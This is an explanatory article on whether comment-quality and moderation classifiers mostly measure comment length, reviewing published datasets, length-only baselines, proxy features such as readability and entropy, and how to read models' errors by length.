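# Do comment-quality classifiers just measure comment length? Shortcuts in moderation models and how to detect them

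## What do comment-quality classifiers score, and when is a feature a shortcut?

A comment-quality classifier is a model that scores or labels an online comment for some quality. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use these models because comments arrive faster than moderators can read them. Most of the research concerns two qualities, constructiveness and toxicity. Constructiveness is how much a comment contributes to the discussion, for instance by giving reasons, evidence or a relevant experience. Toxicity is the degree to which a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. This definition of toxicity follows *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public description of Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017.

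A site can use a high toxicity score to hold a comment back or send it to a moderator before publishing it. It can also use a high constructiveness score to move a comment up the page, much as New York Times moderators tag exemplary comments as "NYT Picks". *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) argues for promoting constructive comments as well as filtering out toxic ones, in the hope that people who see thoughtful comments will write better ones.

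A comment can be both constructive and toxic, so the two qualities are not opposite ends of one scale. In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) found that 17.89% of constructive comments were toxic, compared with 21.42% of non-constructive ones. A commenter can insult both candidates in an election and still make a point about whom the parties should have nominated. A site therefore needs a separate model for each quality, and comment length may bias the two models in different ways.

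### From raters to a test score

Building a comment-quality classifier starts with human judgements. For their Constructive Comments Corpus, Kolhatkar and colleagues paid crowd workers 8 cents a judgement to read a newspaper comment and the article it was posted under. The workers ticked characteristics such as "provides evidence" or "unsubstantial", then gave an overall verdict. Three to five workers judged each comment, which counted as constructive if their combined verdict was above one half.

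The developer next splits the labelled comments into a larger part for fitting the model, here 9,600 of 12,000, and a smaller part for testing it on comments it has not seen. The fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the raters' labels as closely as possible. A model that passes the test can then label comments that nobody has rated. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks, used about 100,000 human-labelled Wikipedia comments to produce 63 million machine-labelled ones in this way. The fitting procedure usually uses only the text and the final label. If word count correlates with the raters' labels, nothing in the procedure makes the model rely on the raters' reasons rather than on word count.

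Several figures sum up how well a model did on the test. Take 100 test comments, of which raters called 50 constructive and 50 poor, and a classifier that marks 60 of them as constructive, 45 correctly. The other 15 are false positives, poor comments scored as constructive. The 5 constructive comments that the classifier missed are false negatives. (For a toxicity model, a false positive is a harmless comment that it flags, and a false negative is a toxic one that it lets through.) Precision is the share of the marked comments that deserved the mark, 45 of 60 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the constructive comments that the classifier found, 45 of 50 or 0.90. F1 combines them in a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

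$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, but a useless one can still get a score that looks respectable. A program that called all 100 comments constructive would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

Unlike F1, AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as "constructive". It is the probability that a randomly drawn constructive comment scores higher than a randomly drawn poor one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two constructive comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two poor ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the constructive comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

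Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Four comments of 10, 20, 30 and 40 words with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a correlation of 1 between length and score. Swapping the two middle scores lowers the correlation to 0.8. Kolhatkar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between their raters' constructiveness judgments and Perspective's toxicity scores for the same comments. The newspaper had already moderated those comments, so few were very toxic, and the relation could be stronger in unmoderated comments.

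### Shortcuts

A classifier that relies on word count can reach the same F1 as one that relies on the quality of a comment's arguments. Word count would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what the label means, so a model that relies on it fails when conditions change. The idea in this form comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy experiment. A small network was trained to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners, because it had learned to use their position and ignore their shape.

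This also happens outside toy problems. One of their cases is a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Neither failure could have shown up in the ordinary test. Developers usually split their data at random, so the test set has the same patterns as the training set, including the accidental ones. Geirhos and colleagues add that more data of the same kind does not fix this, because large datasets have systematic biases too. A shortcut shows up in a test where the suspect feature no longer predicts the label, such as one that uses long comments with no substance and short comments with plenty.

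### Three roles of length

Whether length counts as a shortcut depends on why it correlates with the label, which could happen for three different reasons.

Length can be real evidence of a comment's quality. Kolhatkar and colleagues observe that people who want to contribute something tend to write more. Giving a reason or telling a personal story takes words, and one of their examples of a non-constructive comment, "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!", is too short to include either. A classifier that gives five-word comments a low score will therefore mostly be right.

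*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such cases using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature changes the label in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label in an example that has neither. A famous director's name in a film review scores low on both, since swapping it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Removing the word "not" can turn a contradiction into something else, so even an ideal reader must attend to it, although it doesn't determine the label by itself.

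Joshi and colleagues mention that their scheme could cover text length, but they don't work the case out. Under that scheme, a comment's length is more like "not" than like the director's name. Cutting a constructive comment to its first eight words usually removes its reasons, while adding eighty empty words to a poor comment doesn't improve it. The fit is loose, though, because a good editor can halve a comment and keep its argument. Length is therefore a by-product of giving reasons and not part of what makes those reasons good.

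The way a dataset was collected can also make length predict the label. Joshi and colleagues explain that an irrelevant feature can correlate with the label because both have a common cause, as when a search engine returns mostly positive reviews of famous films. A likely example in comment research is a training set that Kolhatkar and colleagues used, which took its constructive comments from the New York Times Picks and its non-constructive ones from poor threads on Yahoo News. Any difference in how the two readerships write, including length, then helps predict the label, whatever the comments say. Kolhatkar and colleagues call it "never ideal" to draw the two classes from different sources.

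Irrelevant and necessary features call for different treatment. Two common remedies are to balance the training data so that the feature and the label are no longer correlated, and to remove the feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues found both effective for irrelevant features. For necessary features, balancing did not make the model perform equally well with and without the feature, and removing the feature did significant damage. A developer who treats the whole correlation with length as accidental may therefore discard evidence. The two causes often operate at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a given correlation comes from each.

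The third reason for concern, which doesn't depend on the dataset, is that writers can change the length of their comments at will. Padding a comment with words that add nothing to its content takes a minute by hand and no effort with a text generator. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats situations like this as a game in which one party publishes a classifier and the party being classified may alter its features to get a better result. The paper argues that keeping the classifier secret is a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its results. A commenter who sees long comments at the top of every page can guess, without access to the model, that length helps.

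Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, divide responses to a score into gaming, which changes the score but not the true quality, and improvement, which changes both. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skilled programmers contribute more but contributing doesn't build skill, applicants who add contributions raise their scores without becoming better programmers. If contributing does build skill, they also improve. The data can look alike in both cases, even though skill causes contributions in the first and contributions cause skill in the second. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to reward improvement requires solving this causal problem.

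Comment length is mostly an effect of having something to say, so making a comment longer doesn't usually make it better. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier that looks only at a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement if changing the feature together with the underlying quality is easier than changing the feature alone. For example, a commenter may find it easier to reach 100 words by giving a reason than by adding filler. This exception becomes less plausible as filler gets easier to produce. More recent work allows for both manipulation and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who choose between the two, and in the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), the room for manipulation depends on which classifier the operator deploys.

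A visible score can change what people write. According to a press release by Jigsaw (2021), a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy showed some users a warning that others might find their comment toxic, and 40% of them changed the text. This is Jigsaw's own account, and the study tested toxicity warnings. It did not measure how many people would pad their comments to get a higher quality score.

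A model can therefore be right to use length and still be easy to game because of it. Length is fair evidence of quality in an archive of comments written by people who didn't know about the score. Once the score decides whose comment gets the top spot, commenters have a motive to pad, and a rule that used to work starts to reward filler. Kolhatkar and colleagues call length characteristic of constructive comments, but they also call a classifier built on it "trivially gamed".

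### Perspective and its closure

Much of the research on toxicity scoring, and some of the research on constructiveness, relies on Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, almost two billion times a day. The same page says Perspective let the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments, but in the 2021 press release the newspaper's community editor described an increase of about a third. *Classifying Constructive Comments* had five authors, three of whom worked at Jigsaw, and it used Perspective's scores as inputs to one of its models.

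Jigsaw is shutting the service down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and shrinking demand for a standalone tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a position paper that surveys 241 studies using or examining Perspective, describes the problems with having depended on it. Jigsaw retrained the model without telling users, so results from different years cannot be compared. It never documented who the raters were or what instructions they had, so researchers could measure a bias, such as the over-flagging of African-American English, but not explain it. The paper's most serious criticism is that some of the research was circular. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, trained models on those labels and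 then graded the models with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well because the grading standard contained the same errors. The paper bases this criticism on qualitative evidence and does not measure the size of the effect, but as in the stars and moons example, a test that shares the flaws of the training data cannot reveal them.

To soften the loss, the paper provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Anyone who can still obtain the original texts can compare those scores with length, but testing how a score changes when a comment is lengthened requires a live model, which nobody outside Jigsaw will have.

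General-purpose language models are replacing dedicated comment classifiers. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, someone who asked about the company's Perspective plugin was told that customers now use a language-model triage feature, which each community can adapt to its own needs. Such a model doesn't need a new set of rated comments for each site, because the operator describes in a prompt what counts as toxic or constructive. *Bye Bye Perspective API* objects that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

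The change of method does not eliminate shortcuts either. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews a growing number of studies that find them in large language models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested models of that time, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt was not enough to stop the models from using shortcuts.

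## How well does length alone predict the quality label?

One way to measure this is to build a length-only baseline, a classifier that uses only measures of a comment's length. If it scores as well as a model that uses the words, that model's score is no evidence that it has learned anything about content. Kolhatkar and colleagues found that four simple length measures matched their best neural networks on their Constructive Comments Corpus. Length predicts the label much less well on other datasets, and in one the relationship may be reversed.

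### The Constructive Comments Corpus

The corpus holds 12,000 comments on opinion articles that the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, published between 2012 and 2016. Every comment starts a thread, so none are replies. Workers rated the comments on a crowdsourcing platform. The platform mixed in test questions with answers set by the researchers, and it removed workers who got fewer than 70% of them right.

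The workers agreed unusually well for a judgement of this kind, and were unanimous on two thirds of the comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a dataset of toxicity ratings and 0.45 for one of personal attacks. But the workers could have agreed for a bad reason, such as all giving long comments the benefit of the doubt.

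Kolhatkar and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that workers call a comment constructive because they agree with it. The two judgements had a correlation of 0.56, but when one worker agreed with a comment and another disagreed, they still gave the same verdict on constructiveness 81.2% of the time. This check can't be used for length, because all workers see the same number of words. Word count also had a higher correlation with the label, at 0.65.

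Some evidence suggests that length matters to human judges. A professional moderator relabelled 100 of the comments and agreed with the crowd on 87. For example, she rejected "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted," which the crowd had accepted. She began her explanation with the word "Short", then objected that the comment offered no solution and left no room for other views. Kolhatkar and colleagues also noticed that the examples in their paper followed the length pattern, although they had picked them before they knew how important length was.

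The judges may still have been right. Of the characteristics the workers ticked, "unsubstantial" counted most heavily against a comment, well ahead of sarcasm or disrespect. Unsubstantial comments are presumably often short. Constructive comments also take longer to write, according to earlier research reviewed in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024).

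### Four measures of length against a neural network

The length-only baseline was a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its four features were the number of words, the number of sentences, the average word length and the average number of words per sentence. It reached an F1 of 0.93 on the test comments, the same as BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained on a large body of text and that the researchers adapted to this task. Calling every comment constructive would give an F1 of about 0.70.

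Kolhatkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other groups of features, and then with training and test comments from different sites:

| What the classifier used | Trained and tested on the Globe and Mail | Trained on the Globe and Mail, tested on NYT Picks and Yahoo | Trained on NYT Picks and Yahoo, tested on the Globe and Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Text quality (readability, spelling mistakes, punctuation and others) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
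| Words and short phrases | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Argument words ("therefore", "should", "reason") | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Number of named people, places and organisations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Toxicity scores | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| All features together | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In the first column, the linear classifier did slightly worse with all the features together, including length, than with length alone. It gained nothing from the argument words, although giving reasons is close to what constructiveness means. The workers' own reasons also predicted their verdicts less well than length did. A model that used only the ten characteristics they had ticked reached 0.87, though this figure may not come from the same test comments.

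A correlation of 0.65 is compatible with such a good result because comment lengths don't follow a bell curve. If word counts in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would sort only about 80% of the comments correctly at that correlation. In fact, most comments are fairly short and a few are very long, and the step from 200 to 250 words counts as much in the correlation as the step from 20 to 70. For a classifier that uses a cut-off, it only matters which side of it a comment falls on.

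The other features may also have contributed. Average word length and average sentence length don't necessarily rise as a comment gets longer, and they partly reflect vocabulary and style. Word count alone may well score lower than 0.93, but Kolhatkar and colleagues don't report that result.

### Moving to a different site

When the training and test comments came from different sites, the F1 for length fell from 0.93 to 0.82 in one direction and 0.76 in the other. An earlier paper, *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017), helps to explain the drop. It introduced the practice of training on two sources, with 15,079 Picks as good examples and 15,950 comments from poor Yahoo News threads as bad ones. Kolhatkar and Taboada then tested their models on 1,121 Globe and Mail comments labelled by crowd workers.

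Constructive comments were much longer than non-constructive ones in both the training data (an average of 132 words against 47) and the Globe and Mail test set (100 against 24). But a cut-off halfway between the averages would be about 89 words for the training data and 62 for the test set. A classifier that had learned the first cut-off would reject a 75-word Globe and Mail comment, although a comment of that length at that newspaper is more likely to be constructive. It would also narrowly reject one of the paper's own constructive examples, an 87-word criticism of the idea that women are naturally better leaders.

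Part of the fall in F1 comes from unreliable Yahoo labels rather than from length. Yahoo's raters judged whole threads, so a good comment in a bad thread is labeled bad. When those comments form the test set, as in the middle column of the table, every model scores lower for disagreeing with wrong labels. The strongest models all score between 0.81 and 0.84, and length alone scores only 0.02 below BERT.

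The last column is easier to interpret, because workers had judged each test comment individually. Words and short phrases did best, at 0.84, and improved on their result from the first column, possibly because this training set was three times as large. Length and BERT both did much worse than they had on a single site. We would expect these results if vocabulary carries over between sites better than a cut-off does, and if BERT had learned something like a cut-off. They don't prove that BERT had done so, since it could also have learned other habits of New York Times and Yahoo readers.

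Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) included length as a baseline, reasoning that if it was enough, more sophisticated features might be unnecessary. Length alone reached an F1 of 0.79 on their test set, compared with 0.84 for their best model, which combined argument words, text quality and named entities. Adding length to other features brought no improvement. They concluded that the other features complement one another. However, some of those features also increase with comment length.

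They also tried taking both classes from Yahoo, using comments from constructive threads as the good examples, and F1 dropped from 0.81 to 0.71. They took this as a sign that Picks, which experienced editors choose one by one, are better examples of constructiveness than comments from good threads. That is plausible, but length could also explain the drop. A model trained on long Picks and short Yahoo comments learns to associate length with constructiveness, which also helps on the Globe and Mail test set, where constructive comments are four times as long as the others. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

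The difference in length is smaller within the New York Times. A 2015 study by Nicholas Diakopoulos, which Kolhatkar and colleagues cite, found an average of 127.2 words for Picks and 81.7 for other comments. The ratio is about 1.6, compared with 2.8 between Picks and the Yahoo comments. One reason is that editors choose only a few comments out of thousands and want a range of views and regions, so a constructive comment may not be picked. Taking the bad examples from Yahoo avoids counting such comments as bad, but it introduces differences between the two readerships.

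### When readers supply the label

Readers can vote on a comment for any reason, whereas crowd workers and editors are asked to judge its quality. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) used votes and replies on the Guardian's website as labels. Early comments get more of both because more people see them. To correct for this, the researchers took only the first ten comments under each article and compared each comment's share of the votes with that of other comments in the same position. They then trained models to tell the top 10% from the bottom 10%.

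The most upvoted comments on political articles averaged 76 words and the least upvoted 44. A length-only baseline identified the right class 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, a neural network that processes a comment word by word, managed 71%. For replies, the baseline was right 63% of the time and the network 70%. Length alone therefore achieves at least half of the network's improvement over guessing. The network could have reached the same decisions from the words, though, so these figures don't show that half of what it learned was length.

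Adding more features again didn't always help. A model that combined comment length with readability and the commenter's past record scored higher than length alone at predicting upvotes (65%) but lower at predicting replies (61%).

Risch and Krestel did the same with "helpful" votes on Amazon book reviews. Trained on the top and bottom 10% of reviews, a length-only baseline reached 67% accuracy and their neural network 76%. When they trained on the top and bottom halves but kept the same test set, the baseline's accuracy fell to 34%. They explain that it couldn't learn a suitable cut-off because the two halves had almost the same average length, 1,076 and 1,055 characters.

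A badly placed cut-off can't be the whole explanation. With two classes of equal size, it would pull accuracy down towards 50%, but hardly below. An accuracy of 34% means that the rule pointed in the wrong direction, since reversing a rule that is right 67% of the time gives 33%. The extreme groups averaged 677 and 1,387 characters. If Risch and Krestel list the most helpful reviews first in both cases, as their sentence suggests, then the most helpful 10% were only half as long as the least helpful 10%, while the more helpful half was very slightly longer than the other. A baseline trained on the halves would have learned from that tiny difference to rate longer reviews as more helpful, and would then have been tested on reviews where the opposite was true.

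The Amazon result also shows how much the choice of classes matters. Comparing the two halves suggests that length has almost nothing to do with helpfulness, while comparing the extremes shows a twofold difference. The Guardian's average lengths also describe only the extremes, so the difference between ordinary popular and unpopular comments could be smaller.

Votes raise a further problem, because a long comment may attract more attention without being better liked. The Guardian has only upvotes, but the Austrian newspaper Der Standard also has downvotes, and its editors pin selected comments to the top of the page. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, analysed 1.2 million Der Standard comments, measuring length in sentences and holding other features constant. An increase in length of one standard deviation, a typical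 distance from the average, went with about 3% more upvotes but 8% more downvotes. Judged by upvotes minus downvotes, readers preferred shorter comments. Editors preferred longer ones, and the same increase raised the odds of a comment being pinned by about 9%. On this site, a model trained on upvotes alone would therefore learn to favour longer comments, while one trained on upvotes minus downvotes would learn to favour shorter ones.

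These comparisons make the Constructive Comments Corpus's 0.93 stand out even more. A difference between sites can't explain it, because all the comments come from one newspaper. Extreme classes can't explain it either, because the corpus includes the 10% of comments on which the workers were split. That leaves the question the workers answered, which asked about evidence, solutions and personal experience. These take space to provide, whereas a reader can upvote a six-word joke.

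### Arguments and claims

Research on argument quality has run into the same problem. In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) used one-paragraph arguments from online debates that crowd workers had compared for convincingness. The workers only compared arguments that took the same side on the same topic, so differences in side or topic could not affect their choices. The most common reason they gave for preferring an argument was that it had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning.

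Length alone, with no training, had a correlation of 0.353 with the convincingness scores. A trained classifier with many hand-made features achieved 0.351, and a neural network only 0.270. Length is a weak predictor here, much weaker than the 0.65 of the Constructive Comments Corpus, but it still matched the models of the time. A model's lead over the length-only baseline is therefore worth reporting alongside its score, since a model may be relying on length whether its score is low or high. The text did contain information beyond its length. On the related task of choosing the more convincing of two arguments, a simple model based on word meanings was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the classifier with hand-made features.

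In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, a survey of 83 papers, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) call the predictive power of length "questionable". They also mention a later dataset whose creators restricted the length of the arguments.

A stricter comparison uses two versions of the same text. On Kialo, a debate website, users write short claims and suggest edits to other people's claims, and moderators accept or reject the edits. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) uses the revision histories of 124,312 claims and treats each later version as the better one. Two of the researchers checked 315 revisions and found that 93% were improvements.

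Choosing the longer version was right for 61.3% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best neural network was right for 76.2% of the same pairs. Length partly reflects real quality, because one common type of revision adds a link to a source, which makes a claim both longer and better supported. Other revisions improve a claim without lengthening it, such as changing "insure" to "ensure" or replacing a phrase with a shorter one. Skitalinskaya and colleagues suggest that extra information can improve a claim, but that the claim also has to stay readable and concise.

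In a comment section, people with more to say write more, so length partly reflects how much a writer has to contribute. Two versions of a Kialo claim make nearly the same point, so the difference in their lengths carries little of that information. The lower figure for Kialo fits the view that length predicts quality mainly because it reflects the amount a person has to contribute. The comparison doesn't isolate that explanation, though, because Kialo moderators mostly approve changes to wording and sourcing, while the raters of news comments were looking for something broader.

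### Features that stand in for length

A developer who worries about length might simply leave word count out of the model. This doesn't help much if other features carry the same information. A quick way to spot them is to imagine pasting a second copy of a comment after the first, which doubles the length and adds nothing to the content:

| Feature | Effect of pasting the comment twice |
|---|---|
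| Number of words, sentences, punctuation marks, spelling mistakes or names | doubles |
| Total similarity to Wikipedia articles | doubles |
| Metric entropy | halves |
| Corrected type-token ratio | falls by 29% |
| SMOG readability score | no change |
| Average word length, average words per sentence | no change |

The first row covers several features that seem to measure something other than length. More names may indicate more evidence, and more spelling mistakes may indicate carelessness, but both counts also tend to rise as a comment gets longer. Dividing them by the number of words would remove this effect.

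Metric entropy is less obvious. Potash and colleagues used it to measure how disorderly a text is, in the hope that well-formed arguments would be more convincing. Its first ingredient is the Shannon entropy of the characters, which is high when many different characters occur about equally often:

$$H(T) = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log_2 P(c)$$

Here P(c) is the share of the text T that consists of the character c. Metric entropy is Shannon entropy divided by the length of the text. Metric entropy had a correlation of 0.358 with convincingness, compared with 0.097 for Shannon entropy alone and 0.353 for length alone. Nearly all of its predictive power therefore came from dividing by length. The researchers say they had not planned to test length and did so only because the two entropy measures gave such different results.

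Their comparison of arguments with Wikipedia may have a similar flaw. They represented each argument as the sum of its word vectors and scored it by how well that sum matched Wikipedia articles. The higher-scoring argument was the more convincing one in 76.3% of pairs when they used 30 articles on the debate topics, and in 76.4% when they used about 38,000 random articles. If the method measured factual support, the relevant articles should have done better. Length is a likely explanation, because summing the vectors instead of averaging them tends to give longer arguments higher scores whatever the articles are about.

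The SMOG score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. Kolhatkar and colleagues describe it as a function of comment length and use it to explain why text quality, with an F1 of 0.90, did almost as well as length. The formula doesn't quite support this:

$$\text{SMOG} = 1.043 \sqrt{\text{polysyllabic words} \times \frac{30}{\text{sentences}}} + 3.1291$$

The score rises with the number of polysyllabic words per sentence, meaning words with three or more syllables. Pasting a comment twice doubles both the polysyllabic words and the sentences, so the score stays the same. A comment with two sentences and six polysyllabic words scores 13.0. Deleting the full stop between the sentences raises the score to 17.1, although this adds no words and probably makes the comment worse.

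SMOG can still be correlated with length among real comments. Someone who writes "What a load of tosh" uses no long words and gets the minimum score of 3.1, while someone who explains a policy will use several. This correlation comes from how people write, not from the formula, so it can weaken when they start writing differently. The high F1 of the text quality group probably comes more from its counts of spelling mistakes, capitalised words and punctuation marks than from SMOG. In 2017 the group contained only readability and a score for personal experience, and it reached 0.76 on Globe and Mail comments after training on Picks and Yahoo comments. With the three counts added, it reached 0.81 after similar training, though on a different set of Globe and Mail comments.

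The corrected type-token ratio, a measure of varied vocabulary, complicates the results from Der Standard because it depends partly on comment length. It is the number of different words divided by the square root of twice the total number of words, which limits how high a short comment can score. Ten words, all different, give a ratio of 2.2, while a comment of 100 words with 70 different ones gets 4.9. Repeating a comment's text lowers the ratio, but padding it with new words raises it. Böwing and Gildersleve also assigned zero to comments too short for the calculation.

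Of the features of the text itself, this ratio was the most strongly associated with the editors' choices. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of being pinned by about 73%, compared with 9% for the number of sentences. Because the ratio depends partly on length, some of the 73% probably reflects length, though editors may well appreciate a rich vocabulary too. The 9% figure therefore understates how strongly the editors favoured longer comments.

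## What do a model's errors at different lengths reveal?

A classifier using only comment length matched BERT's F1 on the Constructive Comments Corpus, so we can't tell from F1 whether BERT had learned to measure length or to recognise reasons and evidence. Scores that rise with comment length don't show that a model relies on length, because the raters also tended to label longer comments as constructive. A classifier that matched the raters' label on every comment would reproduce the corpus's correlation of 0.65 between length and label, even if it didn't use length.

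Kolhatkar and colleagues also argue that any good model's predictions should correlate somewhat with length, so they looked at the comments each model got wrong. If a model relies on length, the constructive comments it misses should be short and the poor comments it accepts should be long.

### The errors of four models

The four models compared on the 2,400 test comments are the feature model, a biLSTM, a CNN and BERT. The feature model is the linear classifier with all features, including length. The biLSTM is a neural network that processes a comment word by word in both directions, and the CNN is a neural network that scans it for informative short phrases.

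| Model | Mean length of false negatives (words) | Mean length of false positives (words) | Correlation of score with length, among errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature model | 42 | 63 | 0.75 |
| biLSTM | 45 | 69 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 49 | 59 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 37 | 49 | 0.56 |

Every model's false positives were longer than its false negatives, which Kolhatkar and colleagues take as a sign of "over-dependence on length". The CNN had the smallest gap and the weakest correlation, which they attribute to its design, and they recommend CNNs for this reason. In their abstract, they go further and call the best models effective "independently of comment length". That is hard to reconcile with the table, where BERT shared the highest F1 but had a correlation of 0.56.

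A model can use length sensibly and still show this gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove over-dependence. A small example with invented numbers shows this.

### An invented example

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, each either 100 or 20 words long. Raters call 500 constructive, of which 400 are long and 100 are short. Of the 500 poor comments, 100 are long and 400 are short. The correlation between length and label is 0.6, close to that in the real corpus.

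A length-only rule labels every long comment constructive and every short one poor. It mislabels the 100 short constructive comments and the 100 long poor ones, so its false negatives average 20 words and its false positives average 100 words.

A length-blind classifier that gets 10% of each class wrong at both lengths would miss 40 long constructive comments and 10 short ones, which average (40 × 100 + 10 × 20) / 50 = 84 words. It would accept 10 long poor comments and 40 short ones, which average 36 words. Its false negatives would be longer than its false positives only because most constructive comments are long and most poor ones are short.

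The four real models must have used length or something that grows with it, such as the number of reasons given, because their errors show the opposite of the pattern expected from a length-blind model. In Kolhatkar and Taboada's earlier sample from the same newspaper, constructive comments averaged 100 words and the others 24. If the later corpus is similar, a length-blind model's false negatives would average about 100 words and its false positives about 24. The real models' false negatives averaged 37 to 49 words.

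A classifier can use length without using it too much. Suppose that in each class, at either length, the text clearly points to the right label for 54% of comments, clearly points to the wrong one for 6%, and is ambiguous for the other 40%. A poor comment that imitates the style of an argument, for example, might point to the wrong label. Clear text is then right 90% of the time, while length is right 80% of the time, so the best possible classifier follows the text whenever it is clear and uses length only for the ambiguous comments.

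This classifier is right about 86% of the comments. If it guessed on the ambiguous ones instead, it would be right about only 74%. It misses 24 long constructive comments, all with misleading text, and 46 short ones, of which 6 are misleading and 40 ambiguous. Its false negatives average 47 words and its false positives 73:

| Classifier in the invented example | Accuracy | False negatives (words) | False positives (words) | Correlation of prediction with length, among errors |
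|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 80% | 20 | 100 | +1 |
| Length-blind, 10% errors | 90% | 84 | 36 | −0.6 |
| Best possible with unclear text | 86% | 47 | 73 | +0.31 |
| Same text, guessing when ambiguous | 74% | 84 | 36 | −0.6 |

The length-blind classifier in the second row is more accurate than the best possible classifier only because it is given clearer text. The best possible classifier has the same kind of gap as the four real models, even though length never overrides clear text in its predictions. Its averages are close to the biLSTM's 45 and 69 only because of the lengths chosen for the example. The published pattern therefore shows that the models used length, but not that they used it too much.

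The correlations among errors have the same problem, because a length-blind model would not score zero. Its errors are a representative sample of each class, so if they are split evenly between the classes, length correlates with the labels as strongly among those errors as in the whole dataset. On an error, the prediction is always the opposite of the label, so length's correlation with the predictions has the same size but the opposite sign. That would be −0.6 here and roughly −0.65 on the real corpus if scores were simply yes or no. The CNN's 0.32 is far from what a length-blind model would score, even though it is the value closest to zero.

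The upper end of the scale is misleading too. The length-only rule reaches +1 only because the example has just two lengths. If a model used a 50-word cut-off and its errors were spread evenly between 1 and 100 words, the correlation would be about 0.87. The feature model's 0.75 and the biLSTM's 0.76 are therefore closer to the result of a pure length rule than a comparison with +1 suggests.

A large gap between a classifier's errors on short and long comments does not prove that it overuses length, because the best possible classifier can have the same gap when comments are vague. Suppose a classifier uses length for all the ambiguous comments and also follows length half the time when it contradicts clear text. That is excessive, because clear text is the better guide. This classifier misses 73 short constructive comments and 12 long ones, and it accepts 73 long poor comments and 12 short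 ones. Suppose a second site has vaguer comments, where the text is clear and right for 27% of each class, misleading for 3% and ambiguous for 70%. The best possible classifier for that site makes exactly the same errors, 73 and 12 in each class.

### Error rates in each length bin

Average lengths also don't show how often a model fails at each length, so it is more informative to sort the comments into length bins and calculate the error rates in each. The best classifier in the example misses 46% of the short constructive comments and only 6% of the long ones. A constructive comment of 20 words is therefore almost eight times as likely to be missed as one of 100 words. Among poor comments, the classifier accepts 46% of the long ones and 6% of the short ones.

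Errors must be measured separately for each class. When the classes are combined, the best classifier gets 14% of comments wrong at both lengths, and even the length-only rule gets 20% wrong at both. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tests language models on descriptions of conflict events, reports one error rate for each length group and finds almost no correlation between error and length. Such a result could hide large errors in opposite directions.

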